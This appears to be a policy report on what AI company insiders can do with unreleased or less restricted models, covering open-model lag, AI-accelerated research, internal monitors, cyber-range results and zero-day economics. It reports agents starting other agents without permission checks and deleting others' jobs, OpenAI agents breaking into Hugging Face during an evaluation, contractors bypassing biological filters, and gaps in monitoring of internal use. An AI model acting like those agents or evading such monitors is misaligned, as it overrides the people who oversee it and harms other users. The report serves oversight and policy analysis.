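It is uncertain whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate rose slightly from its earlier period to 2026, while UK AISI's fell, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. SemiAnalysis divides recent AI history into three eras and finds that open models caught up in about half the time in each era as in the one before. They took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and later 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which SemiAnalysis treats as the start of the era of AI agents. But three eras are a short trend, and the results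 depend heavily on the choice of tests. By Raschka's measure, R1 caught up in 130 days, but on SemiAnalysis's tests DeepSeek did not match o1 until it updated R1 four months later.

Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an even more optimistic estimate from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Mozilla calculated that the time horizon of open models was doubling every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both trends continued from a gap of 4.4 months, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. That prediction is a reason to doubt the extrapolation, because a developer that relies partly on distillation will find it harder to progress once there is no better model to copy.

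Benchmarks leave out some of what makes a model useful. SemiAnalysis's staff preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though the open model Kimi K3 beat it on their tests. And few people who can download Kimi K3 can run it, because Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips.

### Adding the time before release

All these measurements start when a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The distance between an open-weight developer and a frontier company's staff is therefore

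total lag = time from internal use to release + time from release to an equal open model

Amazon's open model Ergo, at its release on December 1, 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached at its own release 175 days earlier. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for months before it sold Fable 5. SemiAnalysis assumes that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5's release. If so, Ergo came out 289 days, or about nine and a half months, after Mythos finished training.

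The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that score before Amazon did. It already scored higher when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 148 days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic's total lead over open-weight models was therefore at most 262 days, or less than nine months. It could be shorter, because Anthropic may have improved the model between February and June.

A customer who bought access to Fable 5 waited only the first 114 days. The rest of the wait matters to those who need a model they control, such as a rival developer or a government that does not want to depend on an American company.

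The time before release varies so much between models that we can't simply add four months to every estimate.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Stix and colleagues calculated that a company's lead would grow, assuming that its AI makes its research much faster. By late 2026 there was some evidence about how much faster, nearly all of it from Anthropic.

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a six-level scale developed by Epoch. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached the highest level, full autonomy, in any area Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one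 time.

Anthropic estimated the 26% figure itself from internal messages and documents, and it acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The figure measures the share of work AI leads, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI finished that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

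Another approach starts from the amount of code. Anthropic said its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate that this more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output won't necessarily double the company's progress, because experiments also need chips.

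Employees' own estimates are much higher and less reliable. People using Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered this very weak evidence. In METR's own survey (2026), people who use AI tools typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff, who knew of earlier research showing that people overestimate these gains, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR (2026) had also concluded, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

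### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR published a more direct estimate on November 5. METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, with access to training data, computing figures, interviews and test results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this share very uncertain. If both central estimates are right, AI alone raised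 the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

METR also gave reasons why the speed-up might be smaller. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, which AI developers can train for most easily, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also can't check much of the report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removal by saying that the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, Anthropic has knowledge that would help its rivals and that they don't yet have.

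Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed, but he thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. For a time, Anthropic's staff could see an acceleration that outsiders could not, much as Stix and colleagues had feared.

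According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the improvements in Mythos Preview and said AI had not significantly helped them. Anthropic admitted that it could not publicly substantiate this because the details were sensitive. One of the biggest recent leads may therefore have come from ordinary research and more computing power, which competitors could match without an equally good private model.

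### When a lead keeps growing

A lead grows when the leader's advantage in research speed exceeds what its rivals gain by copying. This can be made precise by measuring progress in "normal months", meaning the progress a frontier company used to make in a month. Let the leader make a normal months of progress each month, and let a rival make b through its own work. Suppose the rival also closes a fraction k of the remaining gap each month by copying, hiring and distilling. If the gap is G normal months, it changes each month by

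a − b − kG

The lead grows while a − b is greater than kG. But a bigger gap leaves more to copy, so if a, b and k stay the same, the gap eventually settles at

G = (a − b)/k

The leader passed the rival's present level G/a months ago, which gives the lag in calendar time.

The table uses invented values for b and k, chosen so that the lag starts at four months. Only the pace of 1.9 comes from METR's estimate.

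| Situation | a | b | k | Gap in normal months | Lag in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI speeds up research | 1 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 4 | 4 |
| Leader and rival both speed up | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1/8 | 7.6 | 4 |
| Only the leader speeds up | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 11.2 | 5.9 |
| Only the leader speeds up, and copying becomes half as effective | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1/16 | 22.4 | 11.8 |

If everyone speeds up equally, the lag stays the same but the difference in ability almost doubles. An outsider who watched only the dates would think nothing had changed. If only the leader speeds up, the gap grows more, but the rival eventually progresses at the leader's pace because it has so much to copy. With the feedback loop that Stix and colleagues describe, the leader's *a* would keep rising, and the gap would never settle unless the rival's *b* kept up. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would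 stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this.

The evidence at the end of 2026 fits the second row best. Open-weight models were still only about three to six months behind released models on most general measures, so there is no clear sign that catching up has become slower. Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei sees only a few months between American developers and puts their lead over Chinese competitors at 6–12 months at best. He used these estimates to explain why a six-week delay was a real sacrifice. The delay would worry him less if Anthropic were pulling away. OpenAI has also reported faster progress, although it attributes less of it to AI.

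So copying and parallel work still seem strong enough to keep the lag from growing, but faster research makes each month of it worth more. This conclusion is weaker for private models than for public ones. Anthropic's acceleration was clearest in models that nobody outside the company could buy, and the open-weight comparisons can't show rivals' progress towards those models until Anthropic releases them or equally good ones.

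Withholding more models could also slow competitors' efforts to catch up. While Anthropic pauses general releases, competitors can't distil its newest models. They can still hire people and do their own research, but they lose one of the fastest ways to learn from a company that is ahead.

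## What employees can use that customers cannot

Even after a model's release, staff may be able to use a version that refuses less, run many more copies of it, and connect it to the company's own code and data.

### Three versions of one model

Refusal training changes the model itself, whereas filters are separate AI systems that watch a conversation and stop the model from answering.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's system card for the pair, so comparing them shows the effect of the outer safeguards but not of refusal training, which both have had. Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models do. Only the helpful-only version lacks both the outer safeguards and refusal training.

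| Version | Refusal training | Filters on biology and cybersecurity | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | Strict | Any customer |
| Mythos 5.1 | Yes | Looser | Vetted people and organisations |
| Helpful-only | No | None | Testers inside and outside Anthropic; total number not public |

Developers make helpful-only versions mainly for testing. If a model refuses to answer questions about weapons, testers can't measure how well it could answer them. Anthropic had this problem in several of its biological and chemical tests of Mythos 5.1, so it took some scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It also tested whether a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an influence campaign, because the finished model refused. Kwon and Casper add that companies use such versions in their own research and development, where an unrestricted model is more useful.

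The helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 still refused occasionally. Anthropic also thought some of the model's weaknesses, such as presenting overoptimistic plans, might be worse in this version. An employee who uses it therefore gets a model that refuses less often but isn't necessarily better.

### What the filters cost customers

Anthropic released the first such pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 at the same price. When Fable 5's filters detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, they passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that more than 95% of sessions involved no such handoff, and that Fable 5 performed as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions.

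An employee who wants help with a contract, a spreadsheet or an ordinary program therefore gains almost nothing from looser filters. If insiders have an advantage in most kinds of business, it must come from earlier access, better models or more computing power.

The filters made a large difference in the restricted fields. With them on, Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. Most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk ones.

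Anthropic's own scientists were using Mythos 5 to design drugs. The company said the model made parts of their work about ten times as fast and produced strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets, which Anthropic was investigating further. In blinded comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic reported these results itself, and the candidates would need much more work before they could become drugs. A biotechnology company that bought Fable 5 would mostly have got answers from Opus 4.8 for the same work. Anthropic planned to give a small number of outside researchers access without the biology filters, but its own staff had a head start on commercially valuable research.

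A reader on the forum Hacker News quoted a passage from Fable 5's system card describing another restriction, which makes Claude less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, for example at building the systems that train them. Anthropic told users when its other filters applied, but not when this one did. The company presumably doesn't impose it on its own researchers, who use Claude for this work. If so, its researchers have a better research assistant than competitors who buy the model.

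### What Mythos 5 could do without safeguards

In a June statement about chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it can give them help beyond what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic treated the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

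That threshold had changed from covering AI that could "significantly help" such actors to covering AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to conclude that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

In Anthropic's tests of the next model, Mythos 5.1, experts used a mostly unrestricted version to develop attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody considered it comparable to a world-leading expert. It also made serious errors, including wrong quantities, which people with relevant expertise were more likely to catch.

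A software engineer with access to the unrestricted model would therefore be much less dangerous than a state weapons programme with the same access. Anthropic's judgement is a strong reason to guard the model against theft, but we can learn little from it about what one employee could do alone.

### Access to the company's own work

Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read a company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Customers can also connect a model to their own code and data, but a developer's staff can connect one to their company's code and data about building frontier AI.

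In one of Anthropic's internal tests, models try to find the causes of technical problems that its staff have already solved. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the company's August report, in which Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. On Anthropic's general index of ability, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz estimates is roughly a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic built it specifically for internal work. A private model can therefore be much more useful to the people who built it than its general scores suggest, and might be worth little to anyone outside an AI company.

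### What 30,000 agents are worth

Anthropic's main internal platform runs 30,000 agents at any one time, far more than any ordinary customer could afford. To compare use per person, we have to assume how many staff share them. Anthropic reports that customers who use Claude Code, its programming tool, average 20 hours a week on it. We also assume that these customers run one agent at a time.

The cost is also uncertain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents worked a combined 800 hours for about $18,000, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. Another model or task could cost several times more or less.

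| Assumed number of staff | Agents per person, day and night | Agent time compared with an average Claude Code user | Yearly cost per person at $22.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 252 times | $5.9 million |
| 3,000 | 10 | 84 times | $2.0 million |
| 6,000 | 5 | 42 times | $1.0 million |

At the same rate, the whole platform would cost $675,000 an hour, or about $5.9 billion a year. Individual staff probably differ widely from these averages. Some agents may be waiting for an experiment to finish, and others may have started many experiments. The agents are also doing the company's work, so the table does not show what an employee could use for a private project.

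A large bank willing to pay $2 million a year per person could give ten agents to each member of an important team, but few individuals, newspapers or campaign groups could afford to. Employees' advantage in the number of agents they can use is therefore mostly over individuals and small organisations, because rich companies can buy much of the same capacity.

Paying more helps customers less when computing power is short. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks and charge subscribers separately for it until it had enough capacity. WVU's *From the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic was rationing access to Claude that summer because it had run out of computing power. Meanwhile, experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, and OpenAI said its available computing power had grown significantly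 since 2025.

More agents don't produce proportionally more results. Suppose that a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of solving it at least once, and thirty give it 79%. If it already succeeds half the time, ten attempts are almost certain to be enough, and twenty more add almost nothing. If it can't solve the problem at all, extra attempts don't help. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gains will be smaller.

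Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. That is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but hard for a political strategy or an investment, where a hundred plausible answers may be no more useful than one. Insiders' extra computing power should therefore help them most in fields such as mathematics, programming and hacking.

### Who has this access, and what they do with it

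No developer appears to have published how many employees can use its helpful-only models or whether staff may use internal models for private purposes. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose roughly how many staff have access to internally deployed models, how senior they are, and what rules govern what they may do.

Anthropic says that when it removed sensitive passages from the public version of one of its 2026 risk reports, it left them available to its technical employees in general. Technical staff, and not only a few executives, can therefore read material that the company considers too dangerous or commercially valuable to publish.

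Anthropic's automated monitors of internal use cover most staff but not all, according to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying records each week. The monitors mainly look for misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving its user or sabotaging a task. They also skip some kinds of non-coding use, though Anthropic logs most of it. An employee who asked for investment advice might therefore leave a record that nobody reads. This is an inference, and Anthropic may have other ways of catching such an employee. It also plans to use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff.

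An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and they deleted other people's jobs before staff stopped them. As far as we know, the employee was not pursuing a private aim, but the incident shows that someone could run powerful agents on sensitive systems without monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said in August that the company was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Some employees could probably also do this on purpose.

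The clearest known case of unauthorised use involved contractors. The Next Web reports that a few people at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used them outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip.

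From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological filters on Anthropic's models for roughly 50,000 contractors, who had permission to use the models but should have faced stricter filters. They exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic later had another model search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is some evidence that most people with extra access don't abuse it, at least in biology.

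There is no comparable search for employees who used a private model to make money or gain influence, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

### Outsiders with fewer restrictions

Some outsiders also have access to less restricted models. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos 5 without its cyber filters at launch, and some outside testers and early customers use models with reduced safeguards before release. Mythos 5.1 was still limited to certain American organisations when it launched, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). But any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could benefit from it indirectly through Claude Security, which uses the model to find flaws in the customer's code and suggest fixes.

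Anthropic has also relaxed some public restrictions. Fable 5.1 lets every customer search source code for flaws, and its filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

Open-weight models narrow the gap between employees and everyone else. Their developers can't enforce filters on copies that other people run, and people have made versions with the refusal training removed. Someone outside an AI company can therefore get an unrestricted model if they accept one several months behind the best closed models on sale. Running it on their own hardware also avoids the logs that an employer would keep, which could matter more to a criminal than having the newest model.

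## Offensive cyber capability held inside developers

Hacking should be one of the easiest fields in which to turn a private AI model into power over other people. An attacker can work from anywhere, needs few or no accomplices, and may break into a network without its owner noticing. If insiders could gain little from a private lead in hacking, they would probably gain even less in fields where they also need factories or voters.

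### What a secret flaw is worth

A zero-day flaw is valuable because the people who could fix it don't know it exists. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys such flaws and resells them to governments, publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into iPhones. Few flaws are worth close to that much, because buyers want one in a widely used, well-protected product, together with a reliable way to exploit it.

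A stock of zero-days loses value when other people find the same flaws and report them, or when a software maker happens to rewrite the faulty code. Using a zero-day can also expose it, because the victim may notice the attack and work out how it was done.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people independently find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined more than 200 privately held zero-days and their exploits. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of those in a private stock each year, and that a zero-day lasts 6.9 years on average. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 reported flaws and found that 15–20% were rediscovered within a year. The estimates probably differ partly because private holders tend to keep flaws that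 are hard to find.

If others find a fraction r of the stock each year, the share that remains secret after t years is

(1 − r)^t

The first two rows of the table use rates from these studies, and the last two use invented rates.

| Share found by others each year | Still secret after 4 months | Still secret after a year | Time until half is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 98% | 94% | 11.8 years |
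| 20% | 93% | 80% | 3.1 years |
| 50% | 79% | 50% | 1 year |
| 90% | 46% | 10% | 3.6 months |

If the 2017 rates hold, insiders who used a private model to collect zero-days for a few months could still exploit most of them years after the public got the same model. Their advantage would therefore last much longer than their exclusive access.

However, both studies describe people searching for flaws by hand. Defenders who search the same code with similar models will probably find many of the same flaws much sooner. But a flaw stays useful to an attacker until someone patches it, and Project Glasswing had already found more flaws than maintainers could fix.

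An insider with a good enough model might not need a stock of known flaws, because the model could find new ones on demand. Patching old flaws would then do less to reduce the insider's advantage. But a stock is easier to take out of the company than the model is, because an employee who loses access to the model can still remember a flaw or write it down.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

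UK AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

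In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt, and its results were still improving at that limit.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance as the reason for the improvement. But the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed to finish. People with access to the newer version could therefore have had a better hacking tool without a product launch to alert outsiders.

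OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same score as the first version of Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* dates these results to about a month after Mythos Preview's launch. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview widely for about eleven weeks by then, so their lead over OpenAI's staff on this test lasted at most about eleven weeks. It was probably shorter, since OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 for some time before UK AISI published its results.

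UK AISI finished a much harder range, Zero Energy, later in the year. Its designers followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a company network and did not deliberately leave a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that two models had solved it.

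| Range | Model | Attempts in which it finished |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
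| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The table leaves out one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated technical fault cut short.

The improvement from one model to the next varied greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't improve on that success rate, but it was much faster, with a median time of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

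OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for at least five weeks while Sol was its best public model. If the internal version was already as good as the one UK AISI tested, OpenAI's staff had a model that could break into networks Sol couldn't. Staff who had GPT-6.2 Astra early gained mainly speed, at least on this test. UK AISI expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, but until it does, we can't tell whether OpenAI's rivals have equally good models.

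The attacks were also cheap. The median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Most criminals could afford that if they could get an unrestricted model, so insiders' greater computing power would hardly matter. The low cost also makes misuse harder to notice, because a few hundred dollars would not stand out in an AI company's computing bill.

### How fast the skills are growing

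UK AISI also measures time horizons on a set of shorter hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

At the faster rate, Mythos Preview's lag of about three and a half months means insiders could delegate hacking tasks about 1.7 times as long as outsiders could, and at the slower rate, 1.4 times as long. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above either trend, so these figures are probably too low.

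UK AISI could not measure the models' time horizons precisely. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI set this limit low so that it could compare models over time. It had timed human experts on just over a third of all the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

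### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

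On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this only the night before, although Altman had already demonstrated the model to politicians in July. Insiders may therefore have a dangerous model before they know how dangerous it is. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

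On September 1, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the test in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and also found and used two zero-days. In tests led by human experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and developed working attacks.

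Astra's abilities still had limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the company's results on real software and hardware by difficulty.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's difficulty ratings don't closely match how hard the challenges are for AI. Astra did much better than Sol at every level except elite, the highest, where neither solved any. A human team that can solve elite challenges may be able to attack targets that Astra can't.

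OpenAI also assigned the rating itself. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI thought its results supported the rating for both Astra models. "First" here means the first OpenAI model to meet OpenAI's standard. Anthropic uses different rules, and its Mythos Preview could already exploit zero-days in April.

OpenAI did not give ordinary customers these skills when it began selling Astra. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. These safeguards preserve much of insiders' advantage until someone releases an open-weight model that is equally good at hacking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects models with hacking ability comparable to Astra's to become openly available during 2027, according to Help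 Net Security.

### What a simulated network leaves out

The Zero Energy network had automatic protection software, but no security team to investigate alerts or disconnect machines while the models attacked it. UK AISI had also turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the network's set-up made the attack easier too. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than UK AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords.

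The NCSC therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The NCSC also saw no evidence that the models could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

Other differences suggest that the test understated the danger. Many real companies may be less secure than Zero Energy, and a human expert could guide the model or give it better tools. UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The NCSC thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

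UK AISI did not test whether an attacker could avoid being identified. Identification would be a particular risk for insiders, because their company may log everything they ask the model to do. An investigator who suspected a developer could compare its logs with the time and method of the attack. The risk would be lower for an executive who could delete the logs.

The ranges also end once the model has taken control. A real attacker who wanted to keep control would have to stay hidden while the owner changed passwords and replaced machines. This matters less to someone who only wants to copy secret files, which the owner can't take back, or to disrupt an election for a day. But an attacker who wanted to govern a country through its computers would need to keep control for much longer.

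In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The break-in is evidence that unreleased models can affect real outside systems, but it was not insider misuse, because the agents were acting on their own.

Most known attackers have not needed a private model. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords. They combined freely available tools with cheap open models or bought access to other models from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers still broke into organisations and disrupted their services. Insiders' advantage is therefore likely to be greatest against well-protected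 targets, since outsiders can already attack poorly protected ones.

### Who could use it

Executives have the most freedom to use a private hacking model, because they decide who has access and how closely the company monitors its use. They could use it to steal a competitor's research or spy on a regulator. Forethought suggests that a chief executive could use AI's hacking skills to insert secret loyalties into other AI systems. It recommends protecting unrestricted models even from senior executives. We know of no executive who has used a private model to attack anyone.

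An ordinary employee would have to get past more controls. OpenAI monitors Astra and tests it in isolated environments, which makes it harder for staff to attack outside systems, but the main purpose of these controls is to catch a model that misbehaves. Someone whose job is to test the model's hacking skills might be able to disguise an attack as a test.

An employee might not need to run the model. Someone who knew about even one of the flaws that Anthropic had confirmed but not yet reported could sell or use it. No such case is publicly known, but a buyer would have good reason to keep the purchase secret.

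Governments are the only outsiders in this group, and their access is the best documented. In August, OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI tested the model from November 10 to 13 with its cyber safeguards switched off, and OpenAI released it four days later. UK AISI had earlier received Mythos Preview before its launch, and then the newer version.

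Public evidence shows governments testing these models, and UK AISI kept its Zero Energy runs disconnected from the internet. But a government could also want such a model for spying. UK AISI works closely with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ also carries out offensive cyber operations. This is not evidence that UK AISI passes models to GCHQ, and testing agreements may forbid it, but outsiders have to trust that the testing is kept separate from GCHQ's spying and offensive operations.

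Governments already keep some zero-days for their own use. In 2017 the United States published the rules its agencies use to decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret. An intelligence agency also has trained operators and chosen targets, so it could probably get more out of an unreleased model in a few days than an employee could.

### What would settle the question

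UK AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the Zero Energy network, and to add active defences to its ranges. The most useful measurements would be how often a model succeeds before a competent security team stops it, and how much more often the best private model succeeds than the best public one.

Researchers could also measure how quickly a private stock of flaws would lose its value by giving two developers' models the same software to search. Suppose that the first model finds a flaws, the second finds b, and m of these are the same. The second model has then exposed a fraction m/a of the first model's stock. If both models were equally likely to find every flaw, the total number of flaws would be about

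N = ab/m

For example, if the models find 200 and 150 flaws, with 30 in common, the second model has found 15% of the first model's stock, and the software has an estimated 1,000 flaws in total. The real total would probably be higher, since both models will tend to find the easy ones. If the overlap were small, a developer could keep most of its zero-days secret even after a rival caught up with it, but if it were large, the stock would lose value quickly once the rival reported what it found.

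Better tests couldn't show whether insiders have misused their access. To find that out, an outside auditor would need to check every use of a model without safeguards against a list of approved projects, and see who had read about unreported flaws. The auditor would need logs from a system that executives could not alter. Records of government use would probably be secret, so the public would have to rely on a court or a parliamentary committee with the power to see them.

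## Private access to persuasion and strategic advice

Persuasion works only on people who pay attention, so an insider whose private model produces better arguments than any human still needs an audience. Hacking can succeed without anyone's cooperation, and strategic advice only has to reach the person who asked for it.

### AI against debating champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with a person or an AI that tried to change their minds, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

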